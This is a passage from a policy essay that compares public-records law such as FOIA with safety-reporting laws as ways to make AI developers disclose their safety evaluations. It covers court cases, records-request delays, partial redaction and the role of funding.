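Critics can also argue that it is enough for officials to have the information, because the public could do little with it. Someone who lives near a polluting factory can move away or complain to the town council, but nobody can move away from a model that helps strangers make a pathogen. Publishing exactly where the model helps may also attract the people most likely to misuse it.

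But people also act on information together, by voting, suing and putting pressure on companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that secrecy leaves society with undocumented risks, and that without thorough records of how developers built their systems, courts will struggle to decide who is responsible for harm. Officials may also fail to act on what they know. The critics' point about misuse is still a good reason to keep the most dangerous transcripts private while publishing conclusions.

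An evaluation may also reveal less than a chemical report does. A factory can measure what leaves its chimney, but testers can miss a model's capabilities if they don't try hard enough to find them. Bommasani and colleagues describe transparency as a means to accountability that often also needs outside verification. A right to read Company A's summary is therefore more useful if someone independent has checked the tests.

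The hazard argument is the most direct reason to publish safety evaluations, and it makes funding almost irrelevant. It would justify publishing the evaluations of both identical models and the hacking results of the company with the translation grant. It would not justify publishing a publicly funded evaluation of a harmless model, though taxpayers might still want to see it to check how their money was spent.

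### Where the comparison breaks down

Legislators wrote public-records laws mainly to let people watch the government. The leading American statement of this purpose came from *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), in which the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a businessman's criminal record on privacy grounds. The Reporters Committee and a journalist had requested the record of Charles Medico, whose family company had defence contracts and who allegedly had improper dealings with a corrupt congressman.

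The Court reasoned that FOIA exists so that citizens can learn "what their government is up to", and that Medico's arrests would reveal nothing directly about the congressman's behaviour or the Defense Department's choice of contractors. It suggested that a request to the department about the contracts themselves would have been more suitable.

Guzman made a similar point in a footnote in the Houston case, writing that there was little to suggest that legislators meant open-records laws to "pry open the sensitive records of private entities". The city still had to release information about its contractors, including the Partnership, so she thought the public could trace the money without reading the Partnership's own files.

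These statements do not make company documents off limits. *Reporters Committee* was about personal privacy, and the exemption for confidential business information has no similar public-interest test. The Court also repeated that a requester's identity and purpose usually don't matter. In practice, people often use FOIA to learn about companies. In 1982, before he joined the Supreme Court, Antonin Scalia complained that they had used it largely to get the government's data about private institutions. But FOIA reveals company information as a side effect of letting the public monitor the government, so it is a weak basis for making companies publish.

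A more practical difference is that records laws cover only documents that already exist. If Company A never tests its model for biological risk, a request for the results produces nothing. A right to request company files could even discourage testing, because developers that test more would have more to hand over. A safety-reporting law can avoid this by requiring the tests as well as the report, as the EU's AI Act does for models with systemic risk.

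Records requests are also slow. Adam Marshall, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026), reports that the federal backlog reached a record high in the 2025 financial year, when the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. He writes that many reporters now use FOIA only for projects with long deadlines, such as books. Even the official timetable is too slow for AI. FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to respond, so the answer to a request filed on the day of the Commerce Department's June order would not have been due until July, after the controls had ended.

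| | Records request | Safety-reporting law |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Someone outside asks for a document | The developer must publish |
| What the public gets | The original document, minus exempt parts | Usually a summary that the developer writes |
| If the developer ran no test | Nothing | The law can require a test |
| When it arrives | Often months after the request | By the model's release, under California's law |
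| Who can go to court | The requester | Usually only the government |

Public-records law works better than safety reporting in some respects. A requester can ask about something the developer would prefer to leave out, read the original document and challenge a refusal in court. Aman and Rookard also worry that companies with a general duty to publish would bury the damaging facts in a mass of harmless ones. A short list of required results would make that harder.

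Public-records coverage can also be all or nothing. If one grant turned Company A into a governmental body, people could ask for payroll records, customer emails and engineering plans unrelated to biology. The company would need staff to search for the documents and lawyers to claim exemptions.

Public-records law can cover part of an organisation rather than the whole. Kentucky opens only the records that relate to publicly funded work, and the Texas statute refers to a "part, section, or portion" of an organisation. Boyd accused the majority in the Houston case of ignoring those words and closing all of the Partnership's books because the Partnership as a whole could survive without the city. Treating an organisation as a single unit can therefore lead to too much disclosure or too little.

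### What carries over

The distinction between general support and payment for specific services is useful beyond records requests because it helps a funder decide when it is fair to ask for publication. When a government subsidises a company's own safety research, the public gets no product in return, so the government can reasonably ask the company to publish the results. When it buys a chatbot at the normal price, it receives something of equal value, and its main concern is whether the chatbot is safe for its staff to use.

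The comparison also holds for exemptions and how courts enforce them. Records laws list the permitted reasons for secrecy in advance, and an agency must justify each refusal under one of them. The state AI laws copied this approach but left the developer to apply the list. Legislators could let a judge or an independent reviewer compare the redacted report with the full version, as judges already do with disputed government documents.

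The duty to release the harmless parts of a document is also worth copying. In *Reporters Committee*, the justices discussed an earlier case in which law students asked the Air Force Academy for summaries of its disciplinary hearings. The courts approved a process for removing the cadets' names and other identifying details, so that the students could learn how the Academy handled discipline without learning whom it had punished. Company A could similarly publish how many stages of making a pathogen its model helps with and how its staff tested this, and leave out the model's answers.

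Releasing documents in part only works if someone checks the government's claims that it can't be done. Bot Mutiny reports that in the lawsuit over the White House's AI framework, the government said it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the 30 records it had found. Some are emails to AI companies about which partners may use a model early. A judge who read them might find that officials could remove the partners' names and release the rest.
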